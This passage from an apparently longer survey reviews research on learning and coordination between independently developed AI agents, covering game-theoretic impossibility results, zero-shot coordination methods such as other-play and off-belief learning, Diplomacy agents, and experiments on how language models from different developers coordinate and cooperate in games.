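"Beliefs in Repeated Games" (Nachbar, 2005) shows that, for a large class of repeated games, no beliefs satisfy three conditions at once. The conditions are that each player can learn to predict the other's play, that the beliefs allow for a sufficiently diverse set of strategies, and that each player has a best response among the strategies the other can learn to predict. If each player believes that the other remembers k rounds, for example, the best response requires a memory longer than k. Broadening the priors does not remove the problem, because a system that prepares for more complicated counterparts becomes more complicated itself.

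The proof relies on what *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) calls an "evil twin". In the asymmetric game, where the players get nothing unless both play B or both play S, suppose player 1 always plays B. A rich set of strategies for player 2 includes always playing S. If player 1 learned that it faced this strategy, it would want to switch to S, so always playing B cannot be its best response in every situation it might have to learn about.

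Norman objects that the evil twin hurts itself too, since it also gets nothing. If players only need to learn to predict behaviour that is close to optimal, learning and best response become compatible in many coordination games, including the asymmetric game. In Norman's example, both players know a limit on how many rounds the other remembers and treat all strategies within that limit as equally likely. The strategies in the proof randomise until the players happen to match, and then keep matching. If both players randomised evenly in the asymmetric game, they would waste one round on average, and the first equilibrium they played would be equally likely to be B or S. A system that insisted on B would not be following this scheme.

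*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) studies games in which each side gains by being hard to predict. Players A and B each turn over a penny once a day. A wants the pennies to match and B wants them to differ. The loser buys the winner a prize, such as an ice cream cone or a milkshake, that depends on which sides the pennies show. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

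Suppose B has alternated between tails and heads for ten days, and tails is next in the pattern. If A predicts tails, A plays tails to match. But if B also predicts well, B foresees this and plays heads to avoid a match, so A's prediction fails. Both can predict well only if at least one of them randomises, and a perfectly rational player randomises only when exactly indifferent between its options. Ten days of play allow only a finite number of forecasts, while preferences can vary continuously, so the chance that any of these forecasts leaves a player exactly indifferent is zero.

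That argument covers players who care only about the current day. Foster and Young extend it to players with any discount factor below 1 and any learning rule based on observed actions. They start from a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium uses all the actions, and add small private variations to the payoffs. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles close to a Nash equilibrium. An outsider might not notice, because the long-run frequencies of heads and tails can still look like equilibrium play.

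*Belief Learning* limits the failure result to players who optimise exactly, whereas trained systems do so only roughly and often pick actions at random. Players in a bargaining problem also usually want their counterpart to predict them correctly. The survey separately warns that if a player's learning ignores what its counterpart wants, the two cannot learn to predict each other's best responses in some games. This warning may matter more for commercial agents, which have to infer their counterparts' payoffs.

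### Beliefs that include the other's beliefs

In the comments on Clifton's April 2020 post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised the regress of beliefs about beliefs. He argued that an agent with a well-specified Bayesian belief about its partner faces neither the equilibrium selection problem nor the prior selection problem. But two agents could not usually both have such a belief, he said, because each would end up with a belief about itself. He preferred to describe the whole difficulty as an agent not knowing who its partner is.

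Michael Dennis replied that game theorists have a standard way to avoid the regress. The agents agree on a set of possible worlds, each of which specifies the outside facts and what every agent remembers. An agent's beliefs about which world it is in then determine its beliefs about what other agents believe. For instance, in some worlds the supplier's agent might have been trained where 90% of factories give in to threats, and in others where half do. If a factory's agent assigns 30% probability to the first group of worlds, it also assigns 30% probability to facing a supplier's agent that expects 90% of factories to give in.

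This makes the beliefs well defined even when the agents have different priors, but each agent may have to reason through many levels of beliefs. A common prior removes most of these levels. Clifton accepted the reply but noted that specifying the common prior is the prior selection problem again. The agents also need the same list of worlds, so the reply does not help two systems that are playing different games.

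Leike and colleagues deal with the regress in another way. They imagine a *reflective oracle*, a device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?" The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p, but may answer at random if it is exactly p. The full definition also covers programs that never finish.

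The oracle avoids a paradox by randomising some of its answers. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then do the opposite of what the answer implies. Any fixed answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the oracle is allowed to randomise in that case.

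Agents with access to such an oracle can have a prior over a class of policies that includes every computable policy and the best responses to priors over that class. Each agent's prior therefore contains a grain of truth about the others. The oracle is *limit computable*, meaning a program can produce guesses that eventually approach the right answers, but nobody can tell when a guess is close enough.

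If the agents also have to learn how their environment works, Bayesian best responses may not be enough to reach equilibrium. An agent that fears a permanent loss will avoid the risky action that would have shown its fear to be unfounded. Leike and colleagues therefore use *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. If all the agents sample from the class in this way, they converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium in any computable environment. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the approach with limit-computable strategies that have a grain of truth in every computable game.

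Learning accurate beliefs about each other does not determine which equilibrium the systems reach. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that two agents using Thompson sampling will not necessarily cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because constant defection is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance.

The choice of oracle can matter as well. In the asymmetric game, suppose player 1 plays B if the oracle confirms that player 2 will play B with probability greater than 1/3, and player 2 plays B if the oracle confirms that player 1 will do so with probability greater than 2/3. These are the belief thresholds for the two players. Three sets of answers are consistent:

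| Answer to player 1's question | Answer to player 2's question | What the players do |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | both play B |
| no | no | both play S |
| yes with probability 2/3 | yes with probability 1/3 | they match four times in nine |

Leike and colleagues give all the agents the same oracle. If instead one developer built player 1 to use the first set of answers and another built player 2 to use the second, player 1 would play B, player 2 would play S, and both would get nothing.

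### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) models *embedded* agents, which have beliefs about whole universes, including their own behaviour, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment and treats its own choices as separate from it. An embedded agent's choice can therefore be evidence about a counterpart that runs a similar algorithm.

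In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above, an agent's choice can depend on r, the probability it assigns to its counterpart making the same move as it does, whichever move that is. Cooperating has an expected payoff of −r − 3(1 − r) and defecting has one of −2r, so cooperating is better if r is above 3/4. Two embedded agents with r = 0.9 both cooperate, and two with r = 0.6 both defect. In each pair the counterpart does make the same move, so what they see gives them no reason to doubt their beliefs. If an agent with r = 0.9 meets one with r = 0.6, the first cooperates and gets −3 because the second defects.

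In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent plays a best response of this kind to its own beliefs. Those beliefs must be correct about what happens, but they can be wrong about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The single-round Prisoner's Dilemma has only one Nash equilibrium, yet embedded agents can settle on cooperation or defection depending on how similar they think they are. The framework explains how agents could cooperate where ordinary best responses would lead them to defect, but it adds possible outcomes and does not determine which one occurs. Its ideal learner, the *reflective universal inductor*, can also start from a prior over universes that depends on the choice of a reference computer, and two developers could choose different computers. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026)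 connects these equilibria to sequence models trained with varied partners.

The forum post *Fixed points in mortal population games* suggests doing without a complete model of the counterpart. Under *infra-Bayesianism*, an agent can have beliefs about only part of its environment, much as Newton's laws predict the path of a falling object but not tomorrow's weather. The grain of truth condition is so demanding because an agent's beliefs must include the counterpart's exact strategy, which a partial model would not have to do.

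### When past behaviour fits more than one model

Even an agent that considers every relevant possibility may lack the data to tell them apart. A model is *unidentifiable* if another model assigns the same probabilities to everything the agent could observe. It is *weakly identifiable* if those probabilities differ so little that a realistic amount of data cannot separate the two models. *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (Clifton, 2021) explains how this can cause bargaining to fail.

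His example is the ultimatum game, which Yudkowsky also used. Suppose the sum is $100 and a responder has rejected every offer of $20 or less. In one model, the responder would give up $15 to avoid unfair treatment and expects refusals to earn it another $5 in later games. In the other, it would give up $5 and expects to earn $15. Both models fit every past decision because only the total affects what the responder does.

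The models make different predictions once both players know that there will be no later games. Under the first model, the responder accepts anything above $15, and under the second, anything above $5. A proposer who thinks the models equally likely should offer slightly more than $15, which the responder accepts under either model, and keep nearly $85. If the proposer gives the second model a probability of 90%, offering just above $5 is slightly better, with an expected value of about $85.50. But if the first model is true, the responder rejects that offer and both get nothing. Watching more games of the earlier kind, however many, would not change the 90%, because both models make the same predictions about those games.

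The same thing can happen with threats. Suppose that a supplier's agent is committed to carrying out any threat it makes, and that it deals with a factory's agent that either yields to threats or never does. The two kinds of factory agent behave identically in ordinary trade. With the earlier payoffs, a gain of 10 or a loss of 50, a threat is worthwhile only if the chance of payment is above 5/6. After 1,000 ordinary deals, two suppliers with different priors are in these positions:

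| Prior that the factory yields | Belief after 1,000 deals | Expected value of a threat | If the factory yields | If it never yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 4 | factory pays | stoppage |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −2 | no threat | no threat |

Both priors contain a grain of truth, and both suppliers can predict ordinary deals equally well. The first supplier finds out about the factory only by making the threat, when it may be too late to avoid the damage, while the second never finds out.

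A supplier would learn only slowly from a slight difference in ordinary behaviour. Suppose that unyielding factories reject the supplier's first price in 51% of deals and yielding ones in 50%. If the factory is unyielding, the first supplier needs about 2,900 deals on average before its estimate of the chance of payment falls to 5/6. At one deal a day, that would take about eight years, and a software update to the factory's agent could make the record irrelevant.

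Some agents will also try to pass for a different type of agent. A factory that would yield to a serious threat has a reason to refuse small demands, as a factory that never yields would, because a reputation for refusing discourages larger demands. Clifton therefore expects identification to be harder between strategic agents than in the more familiar problem of inferring human preferences from behaviour. There are also more models to consider, since each agent has to model how the others model it.

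He suggests that developers choose the initial priors carefully and that agents be able to reason about many models that fit the data equally well. The second precaution would help an agent that had settled on one model and stopped considering the other. It would not have helped the proposer with the 90% prior, who considered both models and weighed them correctly. Only a different prior or a different kind of evidence would have changed that proposer's offer.

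## Conventions formed in separate training

Systems with the same objective can still fail when paired if each has learned a different way of cooperating. Suppose a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal, and a listener has to walk to it. The speaker can send one of 20 symbols, and both players get the same reward, which increases as the listener gets closer to the goal. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol. Each of these codes works perfectly for two players who share it, so self-play doesn't favour any of them. If the listener happens to lean towards the blue landmark when it receives symbol 7, the speaker gets slightly more reward by sending 7 for blue, which reinforces the listener's habit. Another training run starts with different chance leanings and ends with a different code.

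Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trained agents in this game and found that speakers and listeners from separate runs could not communicate. Researchers use the term *zero-shot coordination* for this kind of test, in which agents that trained separately must work together at their first meeting, with no chance to adapt. Most of the games in this section, including all those that language models play, give both players the same reward. Greed, threats and disagreements about fairness therefore cannot explain the failures in those games.

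### Training that avoids arbitrary choices

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) ask which learning rule independent designers should agree on if their agents must cooperate in games nobody can foresee. Their question concerns the learning game, in which each designer's move is the choice of an algorithm.

"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination gives an example in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. The levers have no labels that both players could use, so the nine better ones are interchangeable. An agent trained by self-play learns to pull one of the nine, because its training partner is a copy that pulls the same one. Two agents from separate runs then match one time in nine, for an average reward of about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is unique, so both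 strangers can single it out and earn 0.9.

*Other-play* trains agents to find such options. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the expected reward when the players follow policies π₁ and π₂. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), while other-play maximises

average over φ in Φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where Φ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping two levers that both pay 1. In practice, each agent plays every training episode in its own randomly relabelled version of the game. An agent that always pulls one particular 1-point lever finds its partner there only one time in nine, whereas no relabelling moves the 0.9 lever. Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses other-play, the other cannot do better with any other learning rule, and that no other equilibrium between learning rules pays more.

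The proof assumes a shared reward and a known list of symmetries. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding a game's symmetries is computationally hard. They got competitive results without using symmetries by training a hierarchy of policies, each of which learns to play with the one below. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends other-play to equivalences that are not simple relabellings.

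Much of this research uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give one another hints about colours and ranks, and score up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes a convention that self-play can produce, in which the hint "blue" means "play your leftmost card". A partner trained in another run might take the hint to mean only that certain cards are blue.

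In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) prevent such codes by changing what an agent infers from its partner's past moves. The agent learns a policy π₁ on the assumption that a fixed policy π₀ chose all past actions and that π₁ will choose all future ones. If π₀ acts at random, a hint carries no message beyond its literal content. The method converges to a single policy, so two developers who run it on the same game should get compatible agents. They can also repeat it using π₁ as the next π₀, and so on, which adds inferences about the partner one step at a time. According to *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), the best scores between separately trained Hanabi agents now come from a simpler method, a standard learning algorithm with an unusually large bonus for randomness.

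### Joining a group that already has a convention

An agent could also learn the convention that its future partners follow. Lerer and Peysakhovich train an agent by self-play but add a small sample of situations and the actions that the target group took in them. The agent maximises

expected reward in the game + λ × sum over the sample of log π(observed action | situation),

where λ sets the weight of the sample. The sample does not need to teach the agent how to play, because self-play does that. It only needs to steer self-play towards the right equilibrium.

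In a traffic game, ten agents crossed a grid, earning 1 for each goal they reached and losing 5 for hitting another agent. In some of the 20 self-play runs they learned to drive on the left, and in others on the right. Twenty observations, two for each agent, were enough for a newcomer to learn which side the others used, though far too few for it to learn to drive by imitation alone. In a grid version of the stag hunt, self-play never produced a pair that hunted the stag, so the researchers changed the payoffs to create agents that did. Agents trained with a moderate sample of these hunters' play often learned to hunt, and then earned more than pairs that had trained together without the sample.

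The method assumes that the group's convention is stable and that nobody has a reason to deviate from it. Two developers preparing at the same time have no such group to copy. Suppose one company's cars drive on the left and the other's on the right. If each company retrains its cars on samples from the other, the cars swap sides and still collide. To avoid this, one company would have to keep its convention while the other adapted.

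### Diplomacy learned from scratch

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory and move simultaneously. They often need temporary alliances, and one player's order to support another's attack works only if it matches the attack exactly. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, entirely by self-play in a version of the game without messages. They compared it with SearchBot, which had learned from human games, and with a hybrid that learned from human games and then improved by self-play. The table gives the average score of one agent playing against six copies of another. An equal share would be 14.3%.

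| Lone agent | Six copies of | Lone agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Hybrid | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Hybrid | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Hybrid | 2.2% |

SearchBot may have scored 1.1% because it is the weaker player. Lack of skill is less likely to explain the low scores of the two DORA runs, because they used the same method with different random seeds and each did badly among copies of the other. A lone agent is also at a disadvantage because its six opponents coordinate well with one another, so the scores do not measure mismatch alone. Skill can outweigh a mismatch, since DORA scored 22.8% among six copies of DipNet, a weaker agent trained on human games.

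DORA beat top human players in a two-player version, winning 87% of the points over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for chance. Two-player zero-sum games have no competing conventions, because a strategy from any equilibrium is safe against every opponent. With seven players, the convention depends on where training starts, so the hybrid, which started from human games, learned one that works against human-like opponents. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a later approach that penalises an agent for departing from a model of human play.

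### Language models in the Cat and Dog game

Language models learn from largely similar human text, which might give models from different developers the same conventions. At the University of Oxford, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with nine small games. They studied one of them, Cat and Dog, most closely. Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall and has four options:

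- remove the wall, which costs 5 and shows Bob the animal;
- turn on a light on Bob's side;
- leave the light off;
- end the game for a reward of 1.

Unless Alice has ended the game, Bob can guess the animal, for 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess, for 0.5. All rewards are joint. Removing the wall therefore guarantees 5, while a light code pays 10 if both players use the same one and −10 if they use opposite ones. If Alice thinks Bob will read her code correctly with probability q, using it is better than removing the wall only if

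10q − 10(1 − q) > 5, so q > 3/4.

Two opposite codes are available and the rules favour neither, so q should be about 1/2. Off-belief learning also reaches the safe answer, but for a different reason. Bob treats the light as random and declines to guess, so Alice does best to remove the wall.

The models were told in their prompts that independently developed partners would play the other role and that they should aim for a high score in cross-play, but they still scored well below 5. Playing Alice, Gemini 3 Pro noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then used "light on" for the cat, reasoning that an action usually stands for the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "light on" for the dog the natural convention and did not consider declining to guess.

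Hayler and colleagues then gave each model the same choice 100 times. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on for both animals, so Bob learned nothing from it. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy in both roles. The wording of the game also affected the models' choices, although it did not change the payoffs. GPT models removed the wall more often when the signals were a red and a blue light, and Qwen3-14B removed it less often when the instructions were in German.

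Models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of cases to about 5%, and turned on the light regardless of the animal. When the animal was a dog, the two smaller models removed the wall about half as often as before. Having a copy as a partner helps only if the model chooses the same code in both roles. Gemini 3 Pro did so and could coordinate with itself, but most of the others acted as if they had a consistent code when they did not.

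More reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.23 points at low reasoning effort and 0.86 at high effort, because with longer reasoning it more often assumed a convention that did not exist. Among newer models, the share of trials in which the model removed the wall rose from 0% at low effort to 74% at high effort for Claude Opus 5, from 26% to 49% for Grok 4.5, and only from 6% to 11% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which remained far below the older GPT-5.2. These rates measure how often Alice takes the safe option, so they do not by themselves show how the newer models would score with one another.

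### Programs written before the game

The study also had models write a program for both roles in advance, as a developer might do for a robot. It then paired one program's Alice with another program's Bob. The average scores in Cat and Dog, where the safe strategy earns 5, were:

| Model | One program with itself | Two programs from the same model | Programs from different models |
|---|---|---|---|
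| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most consistent with themselves and did worst with other models. A developer that tested either model only against its own programs would have found almost nothing wrong. Programs from the same Claude model usually clashed, although the middle column is based on only three pairs of programs per model.

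Many programs relied on ordering. They put "cat" before "dog" because of the alphabet, and they put "on" before "off", so "light on" meant the cat. Others read off and on as 0 and 1, so "light on" meant the dog. Alphabetical order can also differ across languages, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

### A shared definition of good coordination

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers give their agents the same short text, a *coordination-friendly definition*. Their handwritten version tells an agent to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. The agent checks whether a different signalling code would work equally well and whether the players could swap roles.

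The next table shows how often GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast failed in each of the nine games when each model played with itself, choosing its actions turn by turn. The first figure is without the definition and the second is with it. A failure is a score at or below the game's threshold, which is zero in Cat and Dog.

| Game | What the players must work out | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
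| Cat and Dog | whether to trust a signal | 53% → 0% | 9% → 0% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | a signal code, over ten rounds | 4% → 0% | 16% → 0% |
| The same, with permuted signals | a code when Alice cannot see which signal her button sends | 8% → 4% | 14% → 2% |
| Tiny Hanabi | the single best code for two cards | 23% → 5% | 10% → 18% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | whether to use one of two equally good codes or a safe option | 21% → 3% | 20% → 13% |
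| Brittle Bridge | who crosses first | 14% → 30% | 10% → 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | who gives way | 0% → 0% | 2% → 2% |
| Matrix Game | which of many similar cells to choose | 34% → 3% | 22% → 16% |
| Permuted Levers | which identical lever to pull, over ten rounds | 2% → 2% | 2% → 2% |

Failures became less frequent in six games for Grok and five for GPT-5.2, but the failure rate does not reflect the drop in scores that the definition caused in Ad-Hoc Conventions. In that game, players who reveal the answer in one round can use it to build a code for later rounds. The definition made both models choose the safe option every time, and their average scores fell to 50.0, from 95.8 for Grok and 82.7 for GPT-5.2. Hayler and colleagues call this under-coordination and consider it preferable to the large losses that a false convention can cause. They expect off-belief learning to have the same weakness,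 because it would treat the signals in earlier rounds as random.

Avoiding arbitrary roles can also lead each player to wait for the other to go first. The researchers modelled Narrow Tunnel on a video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to yield to the other. In Brittle Bridge, the bridge collapses if both players stay on it for too long, with a penalty of 1,000. With the definition, Grok's average score improved from −149.7 to −15.9, which implies that the bridge stopped collapsing. But its failure rate rose because each player waited for the other to step onto the bridge.

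For the pre-written programs, the definition raised the average score between different models in Cat and Dog from −0.51 to 4.46, but it helped little in most other games. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, it lowered the average from 9.53 to 7.10, below the 8 points from the safe option. Without the definition, nearly all the models had converged on one code, A for card 1 and C for card 2, but the definition excludes replaceable codes, even one that everyone already shares.

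Hayler and colleagues also compared the definition with worked examples of successful coordination from three other games. They had Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 play Cat and Dog, with five games for each of the 16 ways to assign the models to the two roles. The average score was about 3.3 with neither aid and 4.3 with the examples. With the definition, every pairing scored exactly 5. The examples did not make coordination reliable, and the size of their benefit is uncertain because there were so few games.

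An automated search then produced a shorter definition, which tells agents to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations the partner might plausibly have. GPT-5.4 proposed changes to the text, and the search kept those that helped programs written by Grok 4.1 Fast in Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. The shorter definition worked better than the handwritten one when Grok chose its actions turn by turn. It also modestly improved scores when programs from different models were paired, but not when both programs came from the same model.

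Models sometimes needed no definition. In a game from *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022), one player shows a card to help the other identify a target. Models from four developers matched human performance, usually by reasoning as people do about which card their partner would have shown otherwise. But neither definition improved their scores in a small version of Hanabi, where they fell well short of the 7.7 out of 9 points that the high-randomness learning method achieves. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1" to point out a newly drawn card that GPT-5.2 could play, but the hint also applied to an older card that was no longer useful. GPT-5.2 assumed that a cooperative partner would never hint at a useless card, played the older card, and lost the pair's only life.

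## How current language models from different developers play

Language models that act for rival companies will often meet in games where, unlike in Cat and Dog, their interests partly conflict, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret. A model that goes for the hare in the stag hunt may have a prior that its counterpart will do the same, or it may have a *disposition*, a tendency to take the safe option regardless of what the counterpart is likely to do. Evidence about the counterpart can correct a mistaken prior but won't change a disposition, so a developer investigating a failure needs to know which of the two caused it.

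### Cooperation across 38 games

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 standard games, which produced 51,906 trials and 826,990 decisions. Each prompt described the payoffs in words, listed all earlier moves and stated the number of rounds. It labeled the options with neutral letters so that a word like "cooperate" could not influence the choice.

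The models differed most in ten games where a player can gain at the group's expense, four of which are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time in these games, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. People cooperate in about 37% of one-off Prisoner's Dilemmas. The models also differed widely in trust games, where one player sends money that the other may or may not return, with trust scores ranging from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. They were much closer together in games of coordination, competition and strategic reasoning. Their coordination scores, for example, all fell between 0.62 and 0.85.

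Cooperation also changed between model generations. It fell in OpenAI's Mini models, from 50.3% (GPT-4o) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1) and 6.3% (GPT-5), and rose in Google's Flash models, from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5% (2.5) and 56.8% (3). Larger models did not follow these trends. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, up from 23.0% for GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 35.7% of the time, down from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. Expectations learned from one release can therefore be wrong for the next, as they could in the vending simulation.

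The timing of cooperation gives some clues about its cause. The last two columns of this table show how often a model cooperated straight after its counterpart had cooperated or defected:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 (last) | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% | 88.7% | 8.8% |
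| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

In the last round of nearly all these games, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the counterpart does, and nobody can retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in more than half of final rounds, while people typically do so in 10% to 20%. Optimism about the counterpart cannot explain this. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation in itself, but does not rule out that it fails to reason back from the end of the game. Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in the tenth and final round, so an agent that based its expectations on the earlier rounds would have predicted that move incorrectly.

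The first round comes before any evidence about the counterpart, so it depends on the prior as well as the disposition. In Affonso's standard Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Suppose a self-interested player thinks that its counterpart plays tit-for-tat with probability g and otherwise always defects. If it opens with cooperation, then copies the counterpart and defects in round ten, it earns 32 against tit-for-tat and 9 against constant defection. Defecting throughout earns 14 and 10. Opening with cooperation is better if

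32g + 9(1 − g) > 14g + 10(1 − g), so g > 1/19.

GPT-5 Nano almost never opened with cooperation, and it hardly ever cooperated after its counterpart had done so. A fixed habit of defecting fits both facts better than pessimism about the counterpart does. Pessimism could explain the opening moves only if the model put the chance of facing a reciprocator at about 5% or less, and seeing the counterpart cooperate should have raised that estimate.

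Cooperation rates did not predict how much a model demanded in bargaining. In the Nash demand game, two players each name a share of 100 tokens and get what they asked for unless the demands add up to more than 100, in which case both get nothing. When models played each other, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the total. Two models that each ask for 32 tokens leave 36 unclaimed. A developer who trained an agent to ask for more from cooperative models would therefore be relying on a signal that does not predict how much those models demand.

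### What the averages hide

Affonso's games include a stag hunt with the payoffs that van Damme used, and Bach or Stravinsky under its older name, Battle of the Sexes, with payoffs of 10 and 7. Affonso does not report separate results for either game, but combines them in a coordination score with other games, including matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching and the other by not matching. Readers therefore cannot tell from the score whether models chose stag or the risk-dominant hare, or whose favourite they settled on in Battle of the Sexes. Even where averages are similar, some pairs could match nearly always and others seldom.

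Only 16 of the 25 models, mostly smaller ones, played each other. Each pair played each game five times. Most of the 16 cooperated no more with other models than with copies of themselves, and cooperative models cooperated less when they played a defector. The other nine, all frontier models, played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, once per game for each strategy. The highest cooperation rates therefore come from models that this study never tested against another developer's model.

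This also complicates Affonso's claim that the developer is the dominant predictor of cooperation, which rests on descriptive averages and not on a formal test. Sorting the 25 published rates by developer accounts for about 40% of their variance, but sorting them at random into groups of the same sizes would account for about 25%. Sorting them by which of the two sets a model belonged to accounts for 36%, compared with about 4% at random. The average cooperation rates within each set are:

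| Set of models | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models against fixed strategies | 70% | 46% | 42% |
| Mostly smaller models against fixed strategies and each other | 40% | 30% | 22% |

Anthropic's models come first in both sets, so the developer seems to matter. It is less clear how much, because the models' opponents cooperated at different rates. Claude Opus 4.6's opponents cooperated in 72% of the rounds to which it could respond, compared with 50% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If Haiku 4.5's opponents had cooperated as often as Opus 4.6's, and it had reacted to them as before, its own cooperation rate in those rounds would have risen from about 37% to 51%. Part of the difference between the opponents is a response to the two models, since strategies like tit-for-tat respond in kind.

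Affonso planned versions of the games with cover stories, stated goals and personalities, but did not run them at scale. A purchasing agent with a budget and a named supplier might behave differently from a model choosing between options J and F.

### Guessing what another model will choose

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) separates models' expectations from their preferences by asking for each on its own. It studies *focal points*, options that stand out enough for people to converge on them without talking. More than 20 models answered 28 multiple-choice questions, taken from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, under three instructions. "Pick" asked for the model's own choice, "guess" asked it to predict what another language model had chosen, and "coordinate" rewarded it for matching another language model.

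Their index multiplies the chance that two randomly chosen players agree by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1, and full agreement on a question with five options scores 5. One Nottingham question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing:

| Instruction | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Pick | 1.46 | 2.80 |
| Guess | 3.58 | 1.89 |
| Coordinate | 4.33 | 2.71 |

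People had different tastes but set them aside and converged on money when they had to match. On this question, the models agreed less when they tried to predict each other than when they simply chose.

When asked to choose among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people mostly converged on Florida, while models tended to take the first option in the list, often explaining that another language model would probably do the same. Aharon and colleagues shuffled the options, so choosing the first one produces a match only if both models happen to see the same option first. Longer reasoning did not improve coordination. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option.

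The models also coordinated better within a family than in a mixed group of Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models. When the prompt placed the model in Nottingham and paired it with a person from there, the average "guess" score on the Nottingham questions rose from 2.01 to 2.47 for the Llama models and from 2.11 to 2.58 for the Qwen models. Two models may agree more easily if each imagines the same kind of human partner than if each tries to predict the other. However, the prompt changed the model's own location as well as its partner's identity, so beliefs about the partner may not explain the whole gain.

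These questions involve no conflict of interest, but another of their tests, the Bargaining Table, does. Two players see numbered discs on a board, and each assigns every disc to one player or the other without communicating. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. When GPT-oss-120B's choices were scored against recorded human choices, the two players together earned about 61 points, compared with 51 for two people and −42 for two players that claimed everything. With the much smaller GPT-oss-20B, the total was about 47. Players can divide the discs by distance, because a disc usually lies closer to one of them. A price negotiation may not offer such an obvious rule, and this test did not pair models from different developers.

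### When similar reasoning helps and when it hurts

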